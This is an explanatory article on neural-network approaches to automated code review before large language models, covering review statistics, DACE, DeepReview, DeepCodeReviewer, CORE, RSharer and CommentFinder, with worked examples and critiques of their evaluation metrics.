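# Deep-learning code review before large language models, and how LLM critics differ

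## What is code review, and which parts of it did researchers try to automate?

In code review, a programmer other than the author examines a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. The practice descends from the code inspections that Michael Fagan described in 1976, in which a group met to go through code line by line. Bacchelli and Bird write in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* that those meetings took so much time that not everyone adopted them. Most teams now use a lighter form, in which reviewers open the change in a software tool when it suits them and write comments next to the relevant lines. From about 2018, researchers trained neural networks on the records that these tools keep, to see how much of a reviewer's work a program could do. Large language models (LLMs) that look for errors in code followed from 2024.

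### One pull request, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop shows a rating for each product, and a developer notices that the page shows the sum of the customers' scores instead of their average. She corrects the code and opens a pull request, a set of code changes that an author submits for review before the project merges them. The review tool shows her change as a diff, a listing of the lines that the change adds and removes, with some unchanged lines around them:

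```diff
@@ -8,4 +8,4 @@
 def average_rating(scores):
     """Average of a product's ratings."""
     total = sum(scores)
-    return total
+    return total / len(scores)
@@ -31,3 +31,3 @@
 def rating_label(product):
     mean = average_rating(product.scores)
-    return f"{mean} points"
+    return f"{mean:.1f} stars"
```

Minus signs mark removed lines, and plus signs mark added lines. This diff has two hunks, or continuous blocks of changed lines, and the lines with @ signs give their positions in the file.

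A colleague attaches a comment to the new line in the first hunk: "This divides by zero when a product has no ratings yet. Return 0.0 for an empty list?" On the second hunk he writes: "nit: we say 'average' everywhere else, not 'mean'." The second comment is a nitpick, a true but trivial complaint. The author accepts both. She renames the variable, puts two lines before the division, and uploads a new version:

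```diff
+    if not scores:
+        return 0.0
```

The reviewer approves, and she merges the change into the project. The tool keeps the first version, the comments, the lines they refer to and the second version.

Many real reviews are similarly modest. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) analysed the logs of about 9 million changes at Google and found that the median change modified 24 lines. Usually one reviewer was enough, and over 80% of changes needed at most one round of responses to comments.

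### What review costs and what it yields

Papers on code review often cite a figure of six hours a week per developer. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) uses it to argue that review is expensive. The figure comes from a 2013 survey run by Bosu, whose dissertation reports an average of 6.4 hours among 287 open-source developers. When 416 Microsoft developers answered the same question later that year, they averaged 4.7 hours. Both groups estimated their time, and Bosu invited only people who had taken part in at least 30 reviews, which excluded occasional reviewers. Sadowski and colleagues instead measured the time from five weeks of activity in Google's tools and got 3.2 hours a week. Part of the difference may be real, because code changes at Google are small. Three to six hours a week seems a fair range.

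Authors also wait. The median review took under four hours at Google, while Czerwonka and colleagues give about 24 hours for Microsoft.

Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 Microsoft programmers why they review code, and the top reason was finding defects. But when the researchers sorted 570 review comments by subject, only a small share concerned defects, and most of those were minor logic errors. Czerwonka and colleagues report that about 15% of comments indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern maintainability, or how easy the code will be to read and change later.

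They describe no sample or method for the 15%. Czerwonka's slides credit the figure to *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews*, a 2015 study by Bosu, Greiler and Bird. In that study, seven Microsoft developers sorted 145 comments on their own changes into categories. If the figure is based on those comments, it represents about twenty of them. Bosu's dissertation describes the same study's result more loosely, as less than a quarter.

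Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* argues that the share of review comments that are about defects doesn't measure the share of defects that reviewers catch. This seems right, because if a reviewer found every bug in a change and also left six comments about naming for each bug, only 14% of the comments would be about defects.

The claim that a third of comments are not useful also comes from Bosu and colleagues. They labelled a further 844 comments themselves, trained a classifier on the combined set, and ran it over 1.5 million comments from five Microsoft projects. The classifier marked 65.5% as useful. This judgement is indirect, but it is close to that of the seven developers, who had rated almost 69% of their own comments as at least somewhat useful. Nitpicks counted as useful, while praise, false alarms and questions from reviewers who wanted to understand the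 code mostly did not.

Two findings from that study matter for automation. The best single sign that a comment was useful was that the author later changed code within one line of the comment, which a program can check from the review log. Comments were also more often useful when the reviewer had reviewed the file before (65% to 71%) than when they were reviewing it for the first time (32% to 37%).

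### Linters and Review Bot

Static analysis tools, which check code without running it, can do some of this work automatically. A linter is a static analysis tool that looks mainly for style violations and common slips, using rules that programmers write by hand. One rule might forbid unexplained numbers in formulas, and another might flag a line that calls a function and ignores the result.

*Reducing Human Effort and Improving Quality in Peer Code Reviews* (Balachandran, 2013) described Review Bot, a program that turned static-analysis warnings into review comments at the software company VMware. When a programmer assigned Review Bot to review a change, it fetched the changed files, ran three Java tools on them, and posted each warning as a comment on the relevant line. Checkstyle checked the code against the coding standard, PMD looked for questionable constructions such as dead or duplicated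 code, and FindBugs searched for about 380 known bug patterns. Human reviewers looked at the change after the programmer had fixed or dismissed every warning.

Balachandran tried the tool on 34 sets of changes that human reviewers had already approved. It produced 6,252 comments, an average of 184 per review, of which 158 came from Checkstyle and 0.5 from FindBugs. Seven developers from the project went through about 1,000 comments and agreed to fix 93% of them, but these were mostly about matters like missing documentation and wrong indentation. The result shows that human reviewers let many small violations through. It provides little evidence about bugs, most of which Balachandran thinks the project's unit tests had already caught.

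Static analysis has remained part of review. Google's review tool shows the output of 110 analysers alongside human comments, according to Sadowski and colleagues. But a rule covers only the problems its author anticipated. A style checker accepts `return total / len(scores)`. A more sophisticated tool might warn of a division by zero, but no general rule specifies whether an unrated product should show 0.0 stars, or that this particular shop uses the word "average". Rules also flag too much code. Balachandran enabled only some checks to limit false alarms, and suggested a learning algorithm as future work to reduce them further and correct the priorities that the tools assigned.

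Past reviews seemed to offer a way to automate code review without writing rules by hand. Google's review tool alone collected about 13 million comments in under two years, many presumably on the design and readability questions that linters miss. The log records what the reviewer wrote and what the author did next, so the examples are already labeled. But it also contains questions, praise and false alarms, and a network trained to imitate it will learn those too unless someone filters them out.

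### The three tasks

Tufano and Bavota (2025), in *Automating Code Review*, count 34 review tasks that researchers have tried to automate, across 119 papers. Many of these papers are about choosing a suitable reviewer, and Review Bot also did this. Heumüller and Ortmeier (2025), in *Previously on... Automating Code Review*, identify the three tasks on which developers spend the most active time.

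| Task | Input | Output | Where the training label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change quality estimation | A code change | A score from 0 (accepted as it stands) to 1 (rejected or commented on) | What the reviewers did with the change |
| Comment generation | A code change, sometimes with the relevant lines marked | A review comment, either an old one retrieved or a new one | The reference comment, meaning the one a human reviewer wrote |
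| Code refinement | A code change, with or without the reviewer's comment | Revised code | The version that the author produced after review |

Heumüller and Ortmeier write these tasks as functions to learn. With *D* for the set of changes, *C* for comments and *F* for fragments of code, change quality estimation is *D* → [0, 1] and comment generation is *D* → *C*. Code refinement is *D* × *C* → *F* when the network receives the comment, and *D* → *F* when it does not. For the first hunk in the shop's pull request, the target output would be 1 for quality estimation, the remark about dividing by zero for comment generation, and the function with its two extra lines for code refinement.

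These labels record what particular people happened to do. A label of 0 means only that nobody objected to the code, which may still be wrong. Refinement has a similar problem, since many revisions of the same code can be legitimate. Heumüller and Ortmeier report that networks do better at refinement when they receive the reviewer's comment. Without it, the network has no information about which of several possible changes the reviewer wanted.

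A network's input also limits which problems it can detect. Most of the quality estimators that Heumüller and Ortmeier surveyed worked from a single change or a fragment of code, and none used the earlier discussion in the review. Suppose the reviewer had asked for `None`, Python's empty value, instead of 0.0. The first hunk would look fine, but the second would crash because Python cannot format `None` to one decimal place. A network that receives only the first hunk cannot detect this, and has less context than the Microsoft reviewers who were opening a file for the first time.

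### The networks

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step so that the output moves closer to the label. To feed code into the network, researchers split the code into tokens, such as names, brackets and operators, and give each token an embedding, a list of numbers that training also adjusts. Tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar embeddings.

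The designs differ in how they combine the embeddings. A convolutional network (CNN) slides a small window along the sequence and detects short patterns wherever they occur. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the tokens in order and updates a running memory, so earlier tokens can influence later ones, although the influence tends to fade over long stretches. A transformer lets every token draw directly on the other tokens in its input, weighting each by its relevance, so the `scores` in the last line of a function can connect directly to the `scores` in its first line. In Heumüller and Ortmeier's survey, CNNs and LSTMs dominate until 2020, and transformers dominate from 2021.

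Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large general body of text or code, often by filling in pieces that have been hidden. Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of the actual task, which here are past reviews. The small pretrained models in this field, such as T5 and CodeT5, have roughly 60 to 220 million parameters. LLMs are also transformers, but they are far larger.

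### The scores

Precision is the share of raised issues that are real, and recall is the share of real issues that the reviewer or program raises. The 15% figure from Microsoft counts comments and leaves out the defects that reviewers missed, so it measures neither precision nor recall.

Bosu and colleagues' test of their classifier can serve as an example, if "useful" stands in for "real". Developers rated 97 of 125 comments as useful. The classifier labelled 105 as useful, and 91 of those were right. Its precision was therefore 91/105, or 87%, and its recall was 91/97, or 94%. F1 combines the two as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is precision and *R* is recall, and comes to 90% here. Useful comments were so common in this sample that labelling all 125 as useful would have given an F1 of 87%.

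For generated text and code, researchers compare the output with what the human wrote. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the human reference. BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences, usually one to four words, an output shares with the reference. Outputs that are too short get a lower score. Both metrics can penalise good answers. For example, `if len(scores) == 0:` does the same job as `if not scores:` on an ordinary list but fails exact match. Similarly, "What if nobody rated it?" makes the reviewer's point but shares no words with his comment.

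Networks trained on review logs imitate people who reviewed human-written code, and researchers score them on how closely they do so. An LLM critic, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, is meant to find errors, mainly in code that another model wrote. OpenAI's researchers set the earlier work aside because their system used much stronger pretrained models and reviewed code written by LLMs instead of people. The training signal also changed, from matching a reviewer's past comment to pointing out a real fault, and it is not obvious which of the three changes made the most difference.

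## Could a neural network predict which changes reviewers would reject?

Of the three tasks, change quality estimation has the simplest output, a single score. Even a rough score could help a reviewer with twenty hunks to read start with the riskiest. In 2019, overlapping groups of researchers at Nanjing University and Singapore Management University published two networks for this task, DACE and DeepReview. Both learned from reviews of open-source Java projects at the Apache Software Foundation.

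### DACE: comparing the old code with the new

Shi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Code Review by Learning the Revision of Source Code*, treated each hunk as a separate example. They labelled a hunk rejected (1) if a reviewer had highlighted lines in it as having an issue, and approved (0) otherwise. The label doesn't record how serious the issue was, so both hunks in the shop's pull request would get a 1, one for the division by zero and the other for the word "mean".

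The researchers dropped hunks that only add or only delete lines, because DACE needs an old and a new version to compare. This filter would exclude the fix for the division by zero, which adds two lines and removes none.

The code around a hunk can determine whether the hunk is correct. Shi and colleagues give the example of a loop that runs while `i<=len`. If an earlier line sets `len` to the array's length minus one, the loop stops at the last element. If `len` is the full length, the same loop runs one step too far and crashes. But most of the surrounding code is irrelevant and identical in both versions, so it can easily drown out the few changed lines. DACE deals with this in five steps:

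1. It takes the old and new versions of the method that contains the hunk, and converts each token into an embedding of 300 numbers.
2. A CNN with windows of two, three and four tokens turns each statement into one list of numbers, made up of the strongest response from each of its pattern detectors.
3. An LSTM then runs over the statements, so the result for a changed line also depends on lines like the one that sets `len`. DACE keeps the results for the changed lines and discards the others.
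4. A paired autoencoder compresses the old hunk and the new hunk into a single list of numbers.
5. Two ordinary network layers turn this list into a score.

The paired autoencoder was the new idea. An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list, which forces the list to retain the important information. DACE has one encoder for the old hunk and one for the new. It merges their outputs by taking the larger number at each position, and two decoders rebuild both hunks from the result. Training minimises

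*L* = *L*(classification) + *λ* · *L*(reconstruction)

where the classification loss penalises wrong verdicts, the reconstruction loss measures how far the rebuilt hunks are from the originals, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Shi and colleagues say that the merged list represents the revision. Nothing in the formula guarantees this, because a list that can reproduce both hunks must also contain whatever they have in common. The better argument for the autoencoder is that average F1 fell from 48% to 37% when the researchers removed it.

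The data consisted of 35,640 hunks from six projects, and reviewers had rejected 769 of them, or 2.2%. DACE's average F1 was 48%. The best of the older methods that Shi and colleagues tried got 27%, and flagging every hunk would give only 4%. If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 48% would mean that about half of the hunks DACE flagged were fine and that it missed about half of the rejected ones. DACE's average AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 83%. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen rejected hunk gets a higher score than a randomly chosen approved one, so guessing gives 50%.

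Results varied a lot between projects. Removing the LSTM, and with it the surrounding code, lowered average F1 to 44%, but this simpler version beat the full one on two of the six projects, scoring 57% against 40% on Aurora. Some of this may be noise. Shi and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other nine. DACE's best F1, also 57%, was on Drill, which had 43 rejected hunks, or about four in each test.

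### DeepReview: the worst hunk decides

*DeepReview* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2019) predicts whether reviewers will approve or reject a whole change. The paper shows a real change to `JdbcRepository.java` with four hunks, only one of which the reviewer rejected. A network given all four as one block of text labeled "rejected" would have no way to tell which hunk was bad.

Their solution was multi-instance learning, a method for data in which the labels belong to groups. Each change is a bag of hunks, and the bag is positive (rejected) if at least one hunk in it is positive. For each hunk, DeepReview encodes the old code and the new code with a CNN, and encodes the author's description of the change with another. It joins the three results and passes them through further layers, which produce a score *p* between 0 and 1. The same weights process every hunk. For a change with *m* hunks, the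 score is

*p̂* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₘ)

Suppose the shop's pull request had a third hunk, which corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, and the three hunks score 0.71, 0.15 and 0.08. The change gets the highest of these scores, 0.71, so with a cut-off of 0.5 DeepReview would predict a rejection. A network that averaged the scores would get 0.31 and predict acceptance.

The loss compares *p̂* with what the reviewers did:

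*L* = −Σ [*c*ₐ · *y* · log *p̂* + *c*ᵣ · (1 − *y*) · log(1 − *p̂*)] + *λ*Ω

The sum runs over all changes, and *y* is 1 for a rejected change and 0 for an approved one. The weight *c*ₐ is the penalty for approving a change that reviewers rejected, and *c*ᵣ is the penalty for rejecting one that they approved. The last term, *λ*Ω, discourages extreme parameter values. If the two penalties were equal, a network could get a low loss by giving every change a low score, since reviewers approved most changes.

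With invented values of 9 for *c*ₐ and 1 for *c*ᵣ, the shop's change, which scored 0.71, has a loss of −9 × ln 0.71, or about 3.1, if reviewers rejected it. A score of 0.29 would have given a loss of about 11.1. A score of 0.71 for an approved change is as wrong as 0.29 for a rejected one, but the loss is only about 1.2.

Taking the maximum makes the loss depend only on the highest-scoring hunk. If the reviewer objected to a different hunk, training raises the score of harmless code. Only similar hunks in approved changes can correct this, because training lowers their scores.

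Li and colleagues tested DeepReview on 29,008 hunks from five Apache projects, of which reviewers had rejected 631. They compared it with two classifiers that used word frequencies, weighting rare words more heavily, and two versions of Deeper, an earlier network that predicted buggy changes from features such as the number of lines added and deleted.

| Method | Average F1 | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
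| Word frequencies, logistic regression | 22.4% | 66.6% |
| Word frequencies, support vector machine | 24.3% | 72.2% |
| Deeper, logistic regression | 28.2% | 68.9% |
| Deeper, support vector machine | 22.4% | 60.5% |
| DeepReview | 45.1% | 77.9% |

A version that joined all the hunks into one input did worse than DeepReview on every project, which supports scoring hunks separately. DeepReview's slightly lower F1 isn't comparable with DACE's, because DeepReview's is for changes and DACE's is for hunks. Li and colleagues list 5,878 changes, so up to 11% of them could contain a rejected hunk.

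Li and colleagues also say that labels for individual hunks are hard to obtain. This is a little odd, since DACE used such labels, apparently from the same reviews. The two papers report identical counts of hunks and rejections for four of the projects. More importantly, Li and colleagues kept only reviews in which someone had highlighted a problem, so rejected hunks would probably be even rarer in ordinary use.

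### What a 2% rejection rate does to a good classifier

Suppose reviewers would reject 200 of 10,000 hunks, and a classifier flags 80% of those and passes 95% of the rest. It then flags 160 hunks that reviewers would reject and 490 that they would approve. It is right about 94.7% of all hunks, but about three out of four flags are false alarms. Developers would probably soon stop checking the flags.

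Accuracy hides this, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time. Shi and colleagues avoid accuracy for this reason. F1 is better, but it depends heavily on how common rejections are in the test data. The next table shows the same classifier's results on three sets of 10,000 hunks.

| Share of hunks rejected | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
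| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 38% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 71% |
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 86% |

An F1 score from one dataset is a poor guide to performance on another with a different rejection rate. Heumüller and Ortmeier raise this problem with CodeReviewer, a pretrained model from 2022. Its developers artificially balanced the test data, and a simple decision tree nearly matched its score.

AUC would be the same in all three rows, which makes it a fairer way to compare classifiers across datasets. But a classifier with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. Heumüller and Ortmeier recommend the area under the precision-recall curve instead when one class is rare.

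### Two much higher scores

Two other systems have much higher F1 scores than DACE and DeepReview. Staron, Ochodek and colleagues worked with two companies on classifiers that pick out code for a human to check (*Using Machine Learning to Identify Code Fragments for Manual Review*, 2020). Their CNN achieved a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.70. MCC runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and accounts for both kinds of correct answer and both kinds of error. Heumüller and Ortmeier give the CNN's F1 as 95%.

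A program labeled each change by searching its review comments for keywords that suggested a negative tone, then gave every line in the change the same label. The data included only code that had received comments, so the classifier had to separate code with negative comments from code with other comments. Heumüller and Ortmeier count only 407 examples in the public part of the data, which comes from the Wireshark project. Of these, 73 are positive, which leaves about 29 positives for testing after a 60/40 split.

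Assuming both scores come from data with roughly the same share of positives as the Wireshark data (18%), the F1 of 95% and the MCC of 0.70 are also inconsistent if F1 measures how well the CNN found the problem lines. That F1 would imply an MCC of about 0.94. An MCC of 0.70 would be expected if F1 instead measures how well the CNN found the lines that needed no review, but a program that never flagged anything would then have an F1 of 90%.

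Data preparation also made a large difference. In *Improving Quality of Code Review Datasets*, Staron, Meding and colleagues raised MCC from 0.31 to 0.70 in an industrial case study by changing how they extracted features from the code, although precision fell by 0.05.

Wu, Liang and Zhang (2022), in *Turn Tree into Graph*, reported an average F1 of 82% for their network, SimAST-GCN. It works from each method's syntax tree, which represents how the parts of the code nest. The network removes nodes that add little, then passes information between neighbouring nodes. It summarises each version of the method as a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other.

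Wu and colleagues instead labelled code by whether the project had merged it. Projects sometimes leave code unmerged for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as nobody wanting the feature any more. Of the 109,637 methods in the dataset, 41% count as rejected, and the rate ranges from 6% in one project to 91% in another.

SimAST-GCN's F1 also seems to measure how well it identifies accepted code, whereas DACE's measures how well it finds rejected code. The accuracy figures for the individual projects are only possible if SimAST-GCN's F1 treats accepted code as the positive class. At the dataset's rejection rates, a program that accepted everything would have an average F1 of about 72% by that measure, and it would beat SimAST-GCN on four of the nine projects.

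SimAST-GCN performs well above chance, with an average AUC of 76%. But the best evidence on where the high F1 comes from is how DACE's scores changed when Wu and colleagues ran it on their data. Its F1 rose from the original 48% to 77%, even though it ranked code less accurately, with its AUC falling from 83% to 71%.

### Whole pull requests, with little filtering

In *Towards Automating Code Review at Scale* (2021), Hellendoorn, Tsay and colleagues criticised testing on small, clean or artificially balanced data. They collected 178,127 pull requests with 587,585 comment threads from 245 Java and Python projects on GitHub, and predicted which hunks would receive a comment. They included any type of file or change, with up to 16 hunks per pull request and 1,024 tokens per hunk, but they used only merged pull requests and comments they could match to a later code change. About 10% of the hunks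 had comments.

DeepReview scores each hunk without information about the others, so it would miss problems like the `None` crash in the shop's pull request. Hellendoorn and colleagues addressed this with a two-stage transformer. The first stage processes each hunk separately and averages the results for its tokens into one embedding. The second updates each hunk's embedding using those of the other hunks in the pull request, then outputs a probability for each hunk. The model performed far worse without the second stage.

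They also sensibly made the test harder by including every pull request with comments twice, once as the author first submitted it and once after the revision, when no comments were expected. A network had to detect the often tiny difference between the two versions, because recognising the sort of file that reviewers like to discuss was not enough.

No version of the network reached 50% precision, even when the researchers counted only the few hunks with the highest scores. Its precision was about five times better than picking hunks at random, but Hellendoorn and colleagues call it far from practically useful. For larger pull requests that had at least one comment, the network's top choice was a commented hunk about 40% of the time. The network did better on projects whose earlier reviews it had trained on than on projects that were new to it.

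### Would a larger model have done better?

Hellendoorn and colleagues tried three sizes of transformer, from 4 layers to 12. The larger ones had at most a slight advantage on projects whose history they had trained on, and the smallest did best on new projects. Training also stopped helping after about one pass through the data. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks were memorising examples because there were few general patterns to find.

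Heumüller and Ortmeier's explanation is that the labels are ambiguous. Reviewers comment inconsistently, and 23% of the comments led to no change in the code, sometimes even though the code's author had promised one. They also mention another source of randomness. Fregnan and colleagues found that the number of comments on a file correlates with its position in the review tool's list, which is usually alphabetical. A network that receives only code can't predict a comment that depends on the filename.

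Ambiguity limits precision, and more computing power can't remove that limit. Suppose half of a project's reviewers always ask for a test when one is missing, and the other half never do. A network that doesn't know who will review the change can at best predict a 50% chance of a comment. If it flags every hunk that lacks a test, its precision will be 50%. Hellendoorn and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity contextual, because information about the reviewer could remove it. If a reviewer's attention varies from day to day, the ambiguity is inherent, and extra information won't help much. They did not measure how much of each kind their data contained, and proposed studying this next.

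Ochodek and Staron (2025) later found something similar in *ACoRA*, using a tool that searches past reviews for lines like the one under review. They tested it on two open-source projects and one industrial project, and concluded that differences in the results came more from how consistently reviewers commented than from how well the model found similar lines.

The argument about ambiguity is convincing when the goal is to imitate reviewers. The evidence about size is weaker. The largest network had roughly 100 million parameters, about as many as the small pretrained models, so the experiment can't show what a model hundreds of times larger would do. Precision would also be low if the comments were quite predictable but the networks didn't understand code well enough to predict them. And the test would miss some kinds of progress, because if a better model flagged a real bug that the reviewer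 had overlooked, it would count as a false alarm.

Hellendoorn and colleagues recommended that researchers train networks to provide what developers need, such as the correction of a mistake, instead of copying exactly what reviewers did. Ochodek and Staron point out that a system that only marks code for review gives the reviewer no explanation of why it marked the code or what to check.

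## Could a network choose a fitting comment from past reviews?

The simplest way to produce a review comment is to find similar code in old reviews and reuse what the reviewer wrote there. From 2018, several groups built systems that do this. The first ones used neural networks to judge whether an old comment fitted new code, while two later ones mostly counted shared words.

### DeepCodeReviewer: routine comments for routine problems

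Gupta and Sundaresan (2018), in *Intelligent code reviews using deep learning*, described DeepCodeReviewer, which they trained on Microsoft's internal code reviews. They argued that many review comments concern common issues such as style, documentation and best practices, and that these distract reviewers from important defects. They designed DeepCodeReviewer to handle the common issues and leave finding bugs to people.

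Their patent on the method, *Data-driven automatic code review* (2023), sets out the steps:

1. A program collects pairs of code and comment from past pull requests. It splits the code into the commented lines, the five lines above them and the five lines below.
2. When a new pull request arrives, the program cuts its files into snippets of, for example, 11 lines and splits each snippet in the same way.
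3. It compares the three parts of the new snippet with those of the stored snippets. The comments on the closest matches become candidates.
4. Four LSTMs turn the upper lines, the middle lines, the lower lines and a candidate comment into four lists of numbers.
5. A further network combines the four lists and gives the candidate a relevance score between 0 and 1.
6. If the score is above a threshold, the program shows the comment. Comments fall into types, such as formatting or exceptions, and each type has its own threshold.

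The surrounding lines get their own LSTMs because the reason for a comment often lies just above or below the line it is attached to. Step 3 uses cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers *a* and *b* is

cos *θ* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists position by position and adds up the products, and the bottom corrects for the lists' lengths. For lists of word counts, the fraction equals 1 if the texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words.

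The network in step 5 needs examples of comments that do not fit the code, but review logs contain only comments that somebody thought fit. *Summary Of Intelligent Code Reviews Using Deep Learning*, a 2020 blog post, explains how Gupta and Sundaresan made the missing examples. They paired each snippet with four comments from other snippets, and paired the original comment with the version of the code that the project finally accepted. In the shop's pull request, the remark about dividing by zero would count as relevant to the first version of `average_rating` and irrelevant to the version with `if not scores:`.

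The pair with the accepted code is probably the most valuable of the five. A network can reject most swapped comments by topic alone, for example when the comment is about a database and the code draws a button. This helps little in step 5, where all the candidates come from similar code. Some swapped comments also happen to fit the new code. "Please add a test" suits many changes, but it would be labeled irrelevant in training whenever the program happened to pick it as a swap.

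Heumüller and Ortmeier report that the data contained about 31,000 genuine pairs, and that five unrelated pairs for each genuine one worked best. The area under DeepCodeReviewer's precision-recall curve was 26%. This was 62.5% better than logistic regression on word frequencies, which puts that baseline at 16%. But at a recall of 10%, over 60% of the comments DeepCodeReviewer showed would have been false positives. For every ten fitting comments it found, it would have shown more than 15 that did not fit and missed another 90 that did.

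Gupta and Sundaresan also ran a user study and a survey, and report a good acceptance rate. According to the blog post, 77% of the users thought the tool could be helpful and 66% would recommend it to a colleague. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the tool achieves its stated aim. Testing that would require counting the defects that reviewers find with and without the tool.

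The sample output in the patent is not very impressive either. It shows a short Python program with four comments, which ask for a blank line, a space after a comma, a space after a colon and the removal of another blank line. An ordinary linter would catch all four. DeepCodeReviewer's advantage is that nobody had to write the rules, which would matter more for conventions specific to one team.

### CORE and the problem of unfamiliar names

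Programmers constantly invent names, and a network with an embedding for each word will not have a good embedding for a name it has rarely seen. Siow, Gao and colleagues (2019) tried to solve this in *CORE* by also giving the network the individual characters. A name like `deleteSnapshotListener` may be new, but it contains the letters of "delete" and "snapshot", which a comment might also contain.

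CORE receives only a code change and a candidate comment, without the surrounding file. LSTMs that read in both directions process the words and the characters of each, and the network merges the two results. An attention layer then gives token *i* the weight

*α*ᵢ = exp(*e*ᵢ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ₖ)

where *e*ᵢ is an importance score that the network learns to compute. If a change had three tokens with scores of 1, 0 and 0, their weights would be 58%, 21% and 21%. A final layer turns the weighted summaries of the change and the comment into a relevance score.

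Siow and colleagues collected 57,260 pairs of changes and comments from 19 popular Java projects on GitHub, and added five randomly chosen wrong comments for each change. In the test, CORE ranked 50 comments for each change, only one of which was the reviewer's. Recall@10 is the share of changes where the right comment ranked in the top ten. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank for the right comment, so first place counts as 1 and fourth place as 0.25.

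The first row of the table gives the scores that a random order of 50 comments would get on average. These scores are not from the paper.

| Method | MRR | Right comment first | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.090 | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Word frequencies, logistic regression | 0.089 | 1.9% | 20.1% |
| DeepCodeReviewer, rebuilt | 0.093 | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| CORE without word embeddings | 0.091 | 2.0% | 20.2% |
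| CORE without character embeddings | 0.103 | 2.6% | 23.3% |
| CORE without attention | 0.233 | 10.7% | 49.8% |
| CORE | 0.234 | 11.3% | 48.2% |

Siow and colleagues correctly report that CORE's Recall@10 was 131% higher than DeepCodeReviewer's, but the rebuilt DeepCodeReviewer was hardly better than ordering the comments at random.

The word-frequency method can do no better than chance because it ranks the comments in the same order whatever the code is. Siow and colleagues joined the word frequencies of the change, *x*, to those of the comment, *y*, and fed both to a logistic regression. Its score increases with *u* · *x* + *v* · *y*, where *u* and *v* are learned weights. When the method ranks 50 comments for one change, *x* is the same each time, so the order depends only on *v* · *y*. The wrong comments are a random sample of the right ones for other changes, so the right comment is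 no more likely to rank high than any other.

If Gupta and Sundaresan built their baseline the same way, it had the same flaw. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 16%, and random scores would give about 17% with one genuine pair for every five unrelated ones.

The rebuilt DeepCodeReviewer was at a disadvantage because Siow and colleagues had no access to Microsoft's data, and their own data lacked the surrounding lines. But they quote a Recall@10 of only 22.7% from the original paper. In that paper's test, according to the blog post, the network also ranked one right comment among 49 wrong ones. The original MRR was 0.2, which is clearly better than guessing. Both figures can be true only if the network usually ranked the right comment first when it placed it in the top ten.

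CORE did learn something, but it's strange that it performs so badly when either type of embedding is missing. Those versions may have trained badly, since a network with only word embeddings should still be able to connect a comment about tests with code about tests. Siow and colleagues conclude instead that words and characters compensate for each other's weaknesses. Attention made almost no difference. The formula for *e*ᵢ keeps it between −1 and 1, so no token can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another, which allows little focus in a change with 70 tokens.

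The test was also much easier than the real task, because it had only 49 wrong comments to rank and always included a right one. If nine of the wrong comments rank above the right one, it still makes the top ten. With the same ranking ability, a search of all 40,082 comments in CORE's training data would place roughly 7,000 ahead of the right one.

Siow and colleagues showed CORE's recommendations for the 19 projects to 12 experienced Java developers at Alibaba. The developers had no other tool to compare it with, and all 12 agreed that CORE would help in practice. It put the reviewer's own comment first only 11% of the time, so either many of the other comments were useful too or the developers were being generous.

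### RSharer: borrowing comments from other projects

A small project has few old reviews to search. Guo and colleagues tried to get around this with RSharer (2019). According to Heumüller and Ortmeier, it searches about 78,000 pairs of code and comments from GitHub, Bitbucket, SourceForge and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. RSharer treats the search as clone detection, the task of recognising pieces of code that are copies of each other or do the same job. It converts each piece into a syntax tree and uses a CNN to measure how similar two trees are. Guo and colleagues trained the CNN on a standard collection of clones, ranging from nearly identical text to different code with the same function.

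RSharer suggested three comments for each of 200 code fragments from GitHub. Human judges found at least one reasonable comment for 97 fragments, compared with 68 for an older clone detector. A later version, RSharer+, raised the number to 113.

These numbers are easier to interpret than a ranking among 50, because people judged the suggestions and a comment could count even if no reviewer had made it about that code. But a developer would have to read all three suggestions. If each of the 97 successes included exactly one reasonable comment, only 16% of RSharer's 600 suggestions were reasonable. The standard is also low, since a generic comment such as "consider adding a check here" is reasonable almost anywhere.

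### CommentFinder: counting words

*CommentFinder* (Hong, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2022) uses no neural network and has no training stage. It represents each Java method as a bag of words, which counts how often each token occurs and ignores token order. For a new method, it uses cosine similarity to find the ten closest of about 134,000 stored methods. It then sorts these ten by Gestalt pattern matching, which takes order into account, and returns their comments.

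A single line from the shop's code shows why the second stage is useful. Compare it with two lines that might be in the store:

| Stored line | Cosine similarity to `return total / len(scores)` | Gestalt similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `return len(scores) / total` | 100% | 69% |
| `return total / len(prices)` | 86% | 88% |

The first stored line contains the same tokens as the new code, so its cosine similarity is 1, even though it divides the wrong way round. Gestalt pattern matching finds the longest stretch of characters that the two lines share, then finds more shared stretches on either side of it. The similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both lines. This measure ranks the line with `prices` first, and a comment about empty lists would fit both that line and the new code.

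Hong and colleagues compared CommentFinder with a pretrained T5 model that writes new comments, using the 134,000 examples that the T5 model had trained on. CommentFinder was 49 times faster, and its first suggestion exactly matched the reviewer's comment 32% more often. When each system could make ten suggestions, CommentFinder produced an exact match 51% more often.

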